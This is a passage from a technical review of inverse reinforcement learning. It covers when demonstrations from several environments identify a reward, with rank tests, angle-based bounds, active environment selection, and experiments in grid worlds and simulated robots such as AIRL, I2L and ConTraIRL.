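Most pairs of environments pass the test if they differ in an unstructured way. In this case, the shaping changes in each environment span 20 of the 100 dimensions, and two such spaces always share the constant direction but usually no others. If no pair passes, a third environment may help. The same paper gives a test for three environments, which requires a rank of 3|S| − 1.

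The two environments can also have the same dynamics but different discount factors, as when a patient and an impatient driver use the same roads. Demonstrations from both then identify the reward if and only if the dynamics pass Cao and colleagues' earlier test for state-only rewards. The repeated grass-and-water trips failed that test, so demonstrations with different discount factors wouldn't identify the reward in that example.

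### Using features, or planning for one new environment

The two shortcut environments were enough to find both weights, but they fail the rank test. With the start, the roadside, the grass, the water and the end of the trip as states, the matrix has rank 6, and the test requires 9. They fail because the test allows a separate reward for every action in every state. For example, the learner could add a bonus for choosing the road and cancel it with a penalty for reaching the roadside. The road leads to the roadside in both environments, so neither set of demonstrations can rule this out.

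A reward that is a weighted sum of grass and water alone cannot include such a bonus. For linear rewards, the test adds the features themselves to the matrix. With k independent features, the demonstrations determine the weights exactly if the extended matrix has rank 2|S| + k. In the example, the required rank is 12, and the extended matrix for the two shortcuts has that rank. If some combination of the features is constant, the required rank is one lower, and the demonstrations determine the reward only up to a constant.

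A learner that will face only one known new environment needs less information about the reward. If demonstrations from that environment would not narrow down the reward any further, every reward that fits the first two environments already leads to optimal behaviour in the third. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* tests for this by checking whether adding the third environment raises the rank of the matrix by exactly |S|. If the rank rises by more, some reward fits the demonstrations from the first two environments but leads to a suboptimal policy in the new one.

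The shortcut environments pass this weaker test even without the two features when the new shortcut is all grass or all water. Any shaping term that fits both sets of demonstrations has the same Φ on grass as in water, so the odds of grass versus water no longer matter. The flooded road fails the test. Suppose the learned reward includes a bonus of 2γ for choosing the road and a penalty of 2 at the roadside, which cancel after discounting. Once the road leads into water, the car never reaches the roadside and avoids the penalty. The bonus outweighs the −0.8 for water, so the learner chooses the road.

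### Variables outside the agent's control

Some parts of a reward stay unknown no matter how many environments the learner sees. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. A driver may enjoy sunshine but can't get more of it by choosing a different route. A reward for sunshine adds the same total to every policy, so it doesn't affect what the driver does.

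The same paper proves that in this situation no number of demonstrators can fully identify the reward, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. In each environment, the reward for sunshine is a shaping term for some function Φ of the weather, though Φ depends on how the weather changes there. If the weather can take four values, at least four numbers in the reward therefore remain undetermined, and only one of them is the harmless constant.

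This ambiguity is harmless as long as the driver can't control the weather they encounter. It could matter in a new environment where the driver can drive to a sunnier region. Demonstrations can still reveal preferences that depend on both the weather and the driver's choices, such as a dislike of driving fast in the rain.

### Passing the rank test with limited data

In the grass-and-water example, the learner can solve for both weights if a second shortcut leads to grass with any probability p other than 50%. With real data, however, some shortcuts are much more useful than others. Suppose the learner knows the first shortcut's log-odds exactly but makes an error e in the second's. The error in w₁ is then e/(2p − 1). The table shows the effect of an error of e = 0.01 and the number of demonstrations on the second shortcut that would bring the typical error in w₁ down to 0.017.

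| Chance of grass on second shortcut | Error in w₁ | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.017 | 40,000 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 360,000 |
| 52% | 0.25 | 9,200,000 |

An error of 0.25 is enough to change the learner's decisions. If the learner underestimates the log-odds of the 52% shortcut by 0.01, it concludes that grass is worth −0.05 and water −0.55. It then avoids an all-grass shortcut and loses 0.2, just as it did with demonstrations from only one environment.

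Cao and colleagues warn of the same problem for the general equations. They recommend comparing the largest singular value of the system with the second smallest. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero here because of the constant. If the second smallest is close to zero, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

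Estimating the dynamics from data makes the rank unreliable. Two estimates of the same environment will differ slightly by chance, so the resulting matrix may pass the test even though the second environment adds nothing. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* therefore gives a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is above ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With 5 actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.8ε. A pair of environments that meets this condition may still need a great many demonstrations.

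Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly a learner can do with a pair of environments that barely passes the rank test. Their earlier example has one state with reward 1 and another with reward 0. The demonstrator's actions have no effect there, and the reversed reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. They add a second environment in which the next state is the zero-reward one with probability 0.25, except that one action in the zero-reward state raises this probability to 0.25 + β. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero.

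If β is small, the reversed reward still fits almost perfectly. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the demonstrator takes the special action about 49.8% of the time, while the reversed reward predicts 50.2%. A learner would have to see about 200,000 choices in that state for the gap between 49.8% and an even split to reach two standard errors. A learner that settles on the reversed reward can do very badly in a third environment, where one action keeps the agent in the zero-reward state and every other choice in either state leads to the good one. When it is in the zero-reward state, the learner chooses to stay about 96% of the time. It loses about 4.81 of the roughly 16.2 that the best policy earns, with the bonus for randomness included in both figures. The paper's own version of this environment, described earlier, places the special action in the good state and gives a loss of only about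 1.1.

### How different the environments need to be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the second principal angle θ₂ between the two environments' shaping directions, which is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test. Under the same assumptions as their theorem about small changes, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are the same constants as in that theorem, and ε̂ is now the larger of the two demonstrators' losses when scored by the learned reward.

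The bound depends on the angle because limited data widen each line of possible rewards into a band. The true reward lies where the two bands overlap. This overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel. The distance from its centre to its farthest corner is the half-width of a band divided by sin(θ₂/2), and squaring this distance gives the expression in the bound. The lines for the 50% and 80% shortcuts cross at 31 degrees, where 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 14. For the 50% and 52% shortcuts, the angle is 2.3 degrees and the factor is about 2,500.

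A wide angle between two demonstration environments thus makes it easier to transfer a reward to any environment. The earlier theorem about small changes needed a narrow angle between the single demonstration environment and the deployment environment.

The theorem covers all possible new dynamics, but its constants are enormous. With two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, its bound on the loss is more than 10¹⁶ times ε̂, even if the environments are at right angles and every policy divides its time equally between the states. The factor grows as the demonstrator becomes less random. A bonus for randomness based on the Tsallis entropy removes the exponential dependence on 1/(1 − γ) and reduces the factor to about 35 billion.

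Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that finds a reward with a small ε̂. It repeatedly computes the best policy for the current reward in each environment, then raises the reward for state-action pairs that the demonstrators visited more than those policies did. Under their guarantee, halving ε̂ takes four times as many demonstrations, so no realistic dataset could make the overall bound useful for this small problem. They note that the bound is worst-case and that its constants may be improvable. The bound still shows that θ₂ is worth checking before collecting demonstrations.

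### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Villin and colleagues ask which environments a learner should choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In each of a limited number of rounds, the learner picks one environment from a fixed list and receives a batch of demonstrations there. The reward is linear in known features, and the demonstrator is entropy-regularised with a known λ.

They measure the information in an environment by the curvature described earlier. For a single choice between the road and a shortcut with λ = 1, the information from one demonstration is the matrix

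q(1 − q) x xᵀ,

where q is the probability of taking the shortcut and x is the shortcut's feature expectations minus the road's. The matrices from successive demonstrations add up. The information gain of an environment is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information that it would add to the information that the learner already has. It is high if the environment reveals something about a direction that previous demonstrations left uncertain.

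The learner first cycles through all the environments, because it can't yet estimate the gains reliably. After this warm-up, it requests each batch of demonstrations from the environment with the highest estimated gain, then updates the weights. If requesting one batch at a time is impractical, the learner can choose the whole sequence of environments in advance by computing the gains as if all the weights were zero.

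Suppose the list contains shortcuts with a 50%, 52% and 80% chance of grass, and the learner has seen one demonstration on each. With the true weights, the gains are 0.53, 0.47 and 1.00, so the learner picks the 80% shortcut. The gain of that shortcut then drops to 0.50, so the learner picks the 50% shortcut next. It keeps alternating between these two and never returns to the 52% shortcut, which would add little information beyond what the 50% shortcut provides.

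Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the loss in every environment on the list is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

d⋆ d_U/(nm),

where n is the number of rounds and m is the number of demonstrations per round. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the weights that at least one environment on the list reveals, and d⋆ is a related number that grows when the demonstrations are noisier. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The error in the weights shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, but the loss of an entropy-regularised agent depends on the square of that error.

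The number of environments on the list does not appear in the bound. Adding a hundred near-copies of the 50% shortcut would lengthen the warm-up but would not slow the learning afterwards. If the learner kept cycling through the whole list instead, the bound for that method would grow in proportion to the list's length. The result allows moderately large batches, but beyond a certain size the bound stops improving with m. The result also extends to demonstrators who don't quite fit the model, with an extra error proportional to how far they fall short of optimal behaviour.

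The warm-up is the least practical part of the theory. Its required length depends on the true weights, so the learner cannot calculate it, and it grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration. Even when the list contains only the 50% and 80% shortcuts, the formula gives a warm-up of millions of demonstrations before the guarantee applies.

For environments not on the list, the bound has a second term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to the square of the weights' maximum possible length and to how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. If every shortcut on the list has equal odds of grass and water, the learner can remove this error only by adding an environment with different odds.

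## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Researchers who build a simulated world also write its true reward, so they can compute the best policy under any new dynamics and measure a learner's loss exactly. They cannot do this with people, because nobody knows a person's true reward. Measuring the loss exactly lets researchers check a theory's predictions, as Hao and colleagues did with their sepsis simulator.

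The demonstrators are simulated too. In most of the experiments below, a program computes a softmax policy for the true reward, and the learner uses the same model of behaviour, usually with the correct λ. These experiments can test whether the theory's conditions matter when its assumptions hold, but not whether people satisfy those assumptions.

A learner that assumes the wrong model of the demonstrator can infer the reward poorly. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this with simulated demonstrators that had various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. Learners that assumed the softmax model recovered the reward much less well than learners that knew the bias, and this gap was far larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because it can't see more than four steps ahead. A learner that assumes the softmax model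 concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the one further away. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even tiny errors in the assumed model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but in its experiments the reward error consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator's actual behaviour.

### Exact policies and the rank test

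The experiments in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoid sampling error by giving the learner the exact dynamics and each demonstrator's exact policy. The first experiments use randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. In all 100 random draws, the matrix for the two demonstration environments had the rank required by the test, 2 × 18 − 1 = 35. This agrees with the earlier dimension count, which suggested that unstructured pairs of environments usually pass.

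Two structured environments can also determine the reward up to a constant. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent tried to move up, down, left or right, but landed in a random neighbouring cell instead with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. This difference in noise was enough. The reward depended on actions as well as states, with penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. Two demonstrators with the same dynamics but different discount factors were also enough.

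Adding wind to the grid changes the result. At each step, the wind pushes the agent one extra cell in one of four directions. The wind direction is part of the state, so there are 400 states. The environments differed in how often the wind blew in each direction. As the theory predicts, no number of demonstrators determined the reward, because the agent cannot influence the wind. Each demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed down the reward, and further ones added nothing. But with four demonstrators, the learned reward led to an optimal policy under any other mix of winds. The paper conjectures that four were enough because there are four wind directions. That is plausible, because any mix of four winds is a weighted sum of four sufficiently different mixes, if the weights can be negative. The result covers only changes in the wind, and not changes in what the agent's actions do, such as swapping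 left and right.

The same paper also tests a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines the firm's capital with its productivity, which drifts at random. Each has 20 levels, giving 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 rates of investment. The volatility of productivity is 0.04 in one demonstration environment and 0.02 in the other. The matrix had rank 552, while the test requires 799, so 248 independent changes to the reward would leave both firms' behaviour unchanged. Only one of these is the harmless constant. The theorem about variables outside the agent's control guarantees just 20 such changes, one for each level of productivity. Some of the others arise because investment adds to capital in the same way in both environments, so shaping that depends only on capital fits both.

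Despite this ambiguity, the learned reward transferred to a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, fifteen times that of the more volatile demonstration environment. The two demonstration environments together passed the weaker test, which covers planning in one known new environment, and re-planning in the third environment with the learned reward gave the optimal policy.

The ambiguity disappeared when the learner could use only three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The extended matrix then had rank 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the algorithm recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. But the learner had the right list of features, which an economist studying a real firm could not assume.

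### Finite demonstrations

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested what happens when the learner sees demonstrations instead of exact policies. Their world is a 6 × 6 grid where wind pushes the agent one extra cell with a fixed probability. One demonstrator acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger wind makes the two environments more different, which widens the second principal angle between them. The experiments used wind probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per environment, each 100 steps long. The researchers repeated the experiments for ten random rewards, each assigning 1 or −1 to ten of the 144 state-action pairs.

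They then deployed the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind that always blew, and the other had no wind but rotated the controls so that, for example, the right arrow key moved the agent down. In both environments, the loss fell as the angle between the demonstration environments widened, and the effect was stronger with the rotated controls. The learned reward also came closer to the true one as the number of demonstrations grew.

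These results support the theorem's conclusion that a wider angle helps, but they don't test the size of its bound. The learner could choose any reward whose absolute values added up to at most 1,000, a limit so loose that it makes the bound extremely large.

The learner needed a lot of data for such a small world. Even the smallest dataset contains about 2,800 decisions per grid cell from each demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this need to overfitting, because a learner that matches the observed frequencies also matches their random errors. They expect fewer features to help.

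The algorithm's random initial reward probably contributed too. If a change to the reward barely affects behaviour in either environment, the algorithm corrects errors in that direction very slowly, so some of the initial reward remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that the learned reward depended heavily on the initial reward when the angles were small.

### Designing environments

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design each environment in response to what it has already seen. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and repeats three steps:

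1. For each environment it could build, find the policy with the smallest expected loss under the current distribution.
2. Choose the environment where this policy has the largest expected loss.
3. Observe the demonstrator there and update the distribution.

In their maze task, the demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for reaching any of three goals and −1 for stepping on lava. The learner can move the walls, but not the goals or the lava, and it sees two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that watched demonstrations in the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator had no reason to go further.

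Placing walls at random did not solve this problem. In a second version of the task, the demonstrator kept going to the same goal, so even eight random mazes did not reveal all three. But these mazes are illustrations, and the paper gives no success rate over many runs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues report averages over five random problems with 50 states and 4 actions. The learner saw one demonstration in each of ten rounds, all in environments within an L1 distance of 0.5 of a base environment, and then had to plan in 500 others. Designed environments led to smaller losses than random ones or the base environment alone. They did slightly better even when the learner was tested in the base environment, where a learner that had watched only that environment might be expected to do best.

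A further test used a maze with continuous positions. The learner chose ten layouts from a list of 20, received five demonstrations in each, and then planned in ten unseen layouts. It used a version of Fu and colleagues' adversarial method that learns one state-only reward for all the layouts, plus a separate shaping term for each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100, the learner averaged 71. Learners that used randomly chosen layouts scored 53, and those that received all 50 demonstrations in a single layout scored 52, a difference well within the standard errors of 12 and 7. Copying the demonstrator's actions scored 22.

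More demonstrations in a single layout didn't noticeably improve the learned reward, as the theory predicts. With chosen layouts, the score on the 20 listed layouts rose until about 25 demonstrations, then levelled off at around 65.

The method had less of an advantage with simulated robots, whose bodies and gravity varied between environments. When the method chose the environments, a hopping robot scored 52 and a running robot 35, compared with 56 and 40 when the environments were chosen at random. A swimming robot scored 69 with chosen environments and 53 with random ones, but 130 when it just copied the demonstrator's actions. Changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected the copied swimming policy's performance, so there was little loss for a learned reward to repair.

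### Choosing from a fixed list

Villin and colleagues compared eight methods on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations of 100 steps, either from a set of ten training environments or from one of them. The reward could differ for every state-action pair. The training environments were deterministic, while the 1,000 test environments were new and had random transitions.

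Some training sets were uniformly diverse, meaning that every pair of environments differed by a similar amount. Others were arbitrarily diverse, with some environments that resembled several others and some that were very different from the rest. The table shows the largest loss in any of the 1,000 test environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Training environments used | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
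|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation through all ten | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Copying actions | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learning a reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

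Environment design applies Kleine Buening and colleagues' selection rule to the fixed list. RIME trains one policy to imitate demonstrators in several environments and then uses it in every environment. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner when the classifier misclassifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's.

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, with a loss of 18.18 against 15.05 in the uniform sets and 24.36 against 20.01 in the arbitrary ones. The standard errors were all below 0.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This contradicts the expectation that a reward transfers better than a policy, but it fits the theory, because the algorithm sets to zero the part of the reward it cannot identify and re-planning then optimises an incomplete reward. Copying may also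 have done relatively well because the demonstrator spread its choices over several actions, and the loss here includes the bonus for randomness.

In the continuous maze, by contrast, a reward learned in one layout scored 52, while copying scored 22. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the maze learner was restricted to state-only rewards, while Villin and colleagues' learner was not. If that restriction is roughly correct, it removes much of the ambiguity about the reward.

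With several environments, learning a reward clearly beat copying in the uniform sets, however the learner chose the environments. The choice mattered much more in the arbitrary sets, where rotating through all ten environments gave a loss of 19.59, hardly better than copying from one environment, while active choice reduced it to 12.63. Under active choice, most demonstrations came from the environments that resembled several others and from the most isolated one. In the uniform sets, active choice used all ten about equally, so it had little advantage over rotation.

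All of these losses are small in absolute terms. A loss of 12.63 in the table means 0.1263 less reward, while random actions could earn a total reward of about 9 over 100 steps if rewards were as large as the experiment allowed.

### Where the results depart from the bounds

The uniform sets led to much smaller losses than the arbitrary sets for almost every method, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for pairs of environments would suggest that the arbitrary sets are better for transfer. The second principal angle between two environments averaged about 33 degrees in the arbitrary sets and 2 degrees in the uniform ones. With everything else equal, the bound for an average pair is about 350 times smaller at the wider angle.

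This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit. But pairwise angles are evidently a poor guide to how useful ten environments will be together, because the full set can distinguish rewards that no two of them distinguish well. The angles also don't measure how often the demonstrator reaches each state, which affects how quickly the learner can estimate its reward.

With the settings used here, Villin and colleagues' formula requires a warm-up of more than a billion demonstrations before their guarantee applies. The learner had 100 in total and did best with no warm-up. In the arbitrary sets, using a third of the demonstrations for rotation raised the loss on the training environments by roughly 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled it. The selection rule therefore works well far outside the theorem's conditions, but these results do not test the theorem.

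### Mazes with no way out

Villin and colleagues also ran a test with 100 random mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. The demonstrator earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals with different values. Walls blocked every goal in roughly a third of the mazes. In the rest, the shortest path to a goal ranged from 4 steps to about 44.

With active choice from the start, 20 demonstrations reduced the largest loss across the mazes to the level that rotation reached with 100. A learner that began with a warm-up needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the one that didn't. Active choice also did better than rotation when the list had only 5 or 20 mazes. But when the learner chose the whole sequence of mazes in advance, and so couldn't respond to what it saw, it did worse than rotation.

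The active rule often chose unsolvable mazes. If the demonstrator cannot reach any goal but can still walk around, it moves at random, because no cell it can reach is better than any other. The learner can infer that all these cells have the same reward. This helps because the learner isn't told in advance that ordinary cells have zero reward, and would otherwise have to estimate each cell's reward separately.

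Kleine Buening and colleagues instead state that unsolvable mazes provide no information, and they count it as an advantage that their rule tends to avoid them. Whether an unsolvable maze is informative seems to depend on how much of it the demonstrator can still explore. If walls enclose the starting cell, every action has the same result and the demonstration reveals almost nothing about the rest of the maze, but if most of the maze is open, aimless walking rules out many possible rewards.

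That inference depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator. A person who found every goal walled off might stop moving or keep testing the same wall, and a learner that assumed the softmax model would infer that the person liked being there.

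## Experiments with simulated robots

A simulated robot's state is a list of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so a learner cannot list every state or compute exact policies as it can in a grid world. Researchers instead train neural networks by trial and error and score the results with the simulator's true reward. Low scores are harder to interpret in this setting because the learner may have the wrong reward, or may have failed to find a good policy for the right one.

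### From feature matching to occupancy matching

GAIL, the imitation method with the largest losses in Villin and colleagues' random environments, is an extreme case of feature matching. It uses one feature per state-action pair, so the learner tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy, the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator takes each action in each state. A learner that matches the occupancy exactly earns as much as the demonstrator under any reward R(s, a), including rewards that a short list of features cannot express.

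Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, describe how GAIL does this with a classifier D. The classifier takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts D to maximise

E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))],

and the second adjusts the policy to make this quantity smaller, with a bonus for randomness. With the best possible classifier, the quantity measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is lowest when they are equal. The loop resembles Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The classifier replaces the weights that best separate the demonstrator from the learner, and a few steps of policy improvement replace solving a whole planning problem.

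Occupancy matching has the same limit as feature matching, in a stricter form. Occupancies are features detailed enough to determine the policy, so a learner that matches them exactly must act just as the demonstrator did in every state the demonstrator visited. Under new dynamics, those actions usually lead to different states and so to a different occupancy, in which case no policy can match the demonstrator's occupancy exactly.

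State-only variants of GAIL ignore actions. GAIL-S uses a classifier D(s) to compare the states that the learner and the demonstrator visit, and GAIfO uses D(s, s′) to compare their moves from one state to the next. The learner can therefore use different actions to achieve the same effects. For example, if its car has weaker brakes than the demonstrator's, it can press the pedal harder and slow down at the same rate. But on ice, it may not be able to slow down that quickly however hard it presses.

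### Targets that the learner cannot reach

A change in gravity can make even a state-only target impossible to match. Suppose a one-legged robot takes off with its centre of mass rising at 2 metres per second. It rises 20 centimetres on Earth, but 41 at half gravity, where it would have to take off at 1.4 metres per second to rise only 20. A learner at half gravity can therefore match the take-off speed or the hop height of a demonstrator on Earth, but not both. It cannot match the transitions between states either. In each hundredth of a second in the air, the robot's upward speed drops by 0.098 metres per second on Earth and by 0.049 at half gravity, whatever its motors do.

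Gangwani and Peng tested changes of this kind on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and Half-Cheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The learner received a single demonstration of 1,000 states, without actions, from a robot with the default settings. It then trained with half the gravity, a body twice as dense, or three times the joint friction. The table compares the average total reward over eight runs for direct matching and for their own method, indirect imitation learning (I2L).

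| Robot and change | Direct method | Direct: no change | Direct: changed | I2L: no change | I2L: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, high density | GAIL-S | 5,974 | 923 | 5,240 | 3,975 |
| Hopper, high friction | GAIL-S | 2,130 | 810 | 2,751 | 2,084 |
| Half-Cheetah, low gravity | GAIfO | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker, low gravity | GAIfO | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
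| Hopper, low gravity | GAIfO | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant, low gravity | GAIfO | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

Part of a drop in score may be unavoidable, because a heavier robot may be unable to run as fast as a lighter one. But I2L scored 3,975 on the dense Half-Cheetah, so GAIL-S fell at least 3,052 short of what was achievable there. By the same comparison, GAIL-S fell at least 1,274 short on the Hopper with stiff joints.

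How much performance suffers depends on the robot as well as the change. Doubling the density lowered GAIfO's score on Half-Cheetah from 5,082 to −234, but on Ant the score rose slightly, from 3,452 to 3,667. Versions of GAIL and of Fu and colleagues' method that also used the demonstrator's actions generally did worse than I2L. This fits the argument above, because the demonstrator's actions have different effects on the changed robot.

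### Changing what the learner imitates

I2L trains the learner to imitate its own best runs, including the actions. The learner can reproduce these runs because they took place in its own environment. I2L stores five at a time and scores each by how closely its states resemble the demonstrator's. When the learner produces a better run, that run replaces the worst one in the store, so the stored runs gradually become more like the demonstrator's.

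The justification is an inequality. For any function f that changes by at most L when the state and action move by one unit,

demonstrator's average f ≥ stored runs' average f − L · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If W is small, a function that fits the stored runs well must also fit the demonstrator reasonably well. The size of the store hardly mattered on the low-gravity Half-Cheetah, where even a single run was enough.

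However, I2L still scores runs by their resemblance to the demonstrator's and does not estimate why the demonstrator behaved that way. If the hopping robot's goal were to cover ground quickly, higher and longer hops might be better at half gravity, but I2L would still favour runs that resembled the hops demonstrated at full gravity.

Some other methods give each demonstration a feasibility score, so that the learner gives less weight to behaviour its own body cannot reproduce. This avoids impossible targets, but it may also discard the demonstrations that reveal most about the goal. DYNAIL (dynamics adapted imitation learning) instead corrects the imitation reward, using classifiers trained to distinguish transitions in the two environments.

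RIME, the robust imitation method that Villin and colleagues tested, samples its training dynamics at random and learns a single policy. That policy can work if one way of walking is suitable for every floor the robot will walk on. But the driver approaching a queue should brake late on a dry road and early on ice, so a single policy cannot work there unless the state includes how slippery the road is.

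A more recent method, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), combines demonstrations from several environments. It is meant for robots that must pursue a familiar goal under familiar dynamics when no full demonstration covered that combination. One neural network learns features that depend on the dynamics, and another learns features that depend on the goal. At each stage of the task, the learner tries to match two feature averages, one from demonstrators with the same dynamics and one from demonstrators with the same goal. This is still feature matching, but with learned features instead of a fixed list. The proof that the method transfers assumes that some policy in the new environment can match both averages.

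On Half-Cheetah, Ant, Walker and a swimming robot, the method earned 93% to 97% of the demonstrator's reward in the new combinations of goal and dynamics. When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics varied, it earned 97%, about the same as an earlier method, TraIRL. In simulated feeding, drinking and scratching tasks with rearranged obstacles, it succeeded 62% of the time, twice as often as the next-best method.

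But by default, the learner also received a fifth of the states from one demonstration in the new environment. Its score on Half-Cheetah fell sharply when it received fewer of these states.

| Share of states seen from a demonstration in the new environment | Score relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.27 |
| None | 0.04 |

The three other methods in the comparison also scored close to zero without these states. Full demonstrations from other environments were therefore not enough here, even though they covered both the dynamics and the goal. The cause may be that neural networks can give unreliable outputs in unfamiliar states, rather than that the reward was unidentified. Gui and colleagues use the extra states to correct the reward where the robot reaches states in the new environment that the other demonstrations did not include.

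### Learning a reward and training again

The classic test of re-planning with simulated robots comes from Fu and colleagues. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), changes GAIL's classifier so that it contains a reward. The classifier has the form

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

and π is the learner's current policy. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. In GAIL, nothing is then left to optimise. In AIRL, an output of 0.5 means that f equals log π(a | s), and the two parts of f remain available. The function h can absorb the shaping, so the learner takes only the state-only reward g to the new environment.

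In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. In the demonstrations it had to go left around a wall, but in the new maze the way through was on the right. In another test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant had to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl with its hind legs.

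The table shows average scores over five runs. GAN-GCL is an older adversarial method that classifies whole runs instead of single steps.

| What the learner used after the change | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
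| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward did nearly as well as the true reward, while AIRL's reward that also depended on actions did slightly worse than GAIL's old policy. This fits the theory, because a reward of log π(a | s) favors the old actions, and the new wall blocked the old path.

The ant result is less conclusive. The state-only reward was the only learned reward that got the ant moving forwards, but its score of 130 was far below the 316 that the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward. Either the learned reward left something out or it was harder to optimise. A state-only reward also did worse on the original Half-Cheetah, where nothing had changed. AIRL scored 892 there with a state-only reward and 1,840 with one that also depended on actions, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

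We can learn little about transfer from GAN-GCL's failures. Fu and colleagues report that it performed poorly even in the original tasks, so it had no good reward to transfer, and restricting the reward to states could not fix that.

### The training algorithm matters too

Later tests suggest that AIRL's success depends heavily on the training algorithm. Zhang and Zhou compared two standard ones, PPO and SAC. SAC adds a bonus for randomness and reuses old data, so it usually learns from fewer steps. AIRL imitated the demonstrator faster and better with SAC than with PPO in the original mazes and on the original ant. But the rewards it learned there with SAC transferred poorly in three tests between mazes and in two tests on altered ants, one with the disabled ant and one with an ant whose legs were twice as long.

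Rewards learned with PPO did much better, provided that SAC then trained the new policy. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests. When PPO trained the new policy on the same kind of reward, the results were competitive only in the simplest maze. The poor results from using PPO throughout were therefore partly a training failure, which researchers could easily have blamed on the reward.

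Zhang and Zhou attribute the poor rewards learned with SAC to its bonus for randomness. They derive an extra term in the learned reward, proportional to the average of log π(a′ | s′) at the next step, which ties the reward to the old policy and hence to the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes a demonstrator that maximises reward without any bonus, and the demonstrators in their experiments learned with SAC, which includes one. The SAC version also trained for less time than the PPO version (1.5 million steps versus 5 million in the mazes). So the experiments show that the choice of algorithm matters, but don't establish why.

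*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful control by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch, first in the original environment and then in the changed one. Unidentified directions in the reward do not affect which policy is best in the original environment, so they cannot cause a failure there.

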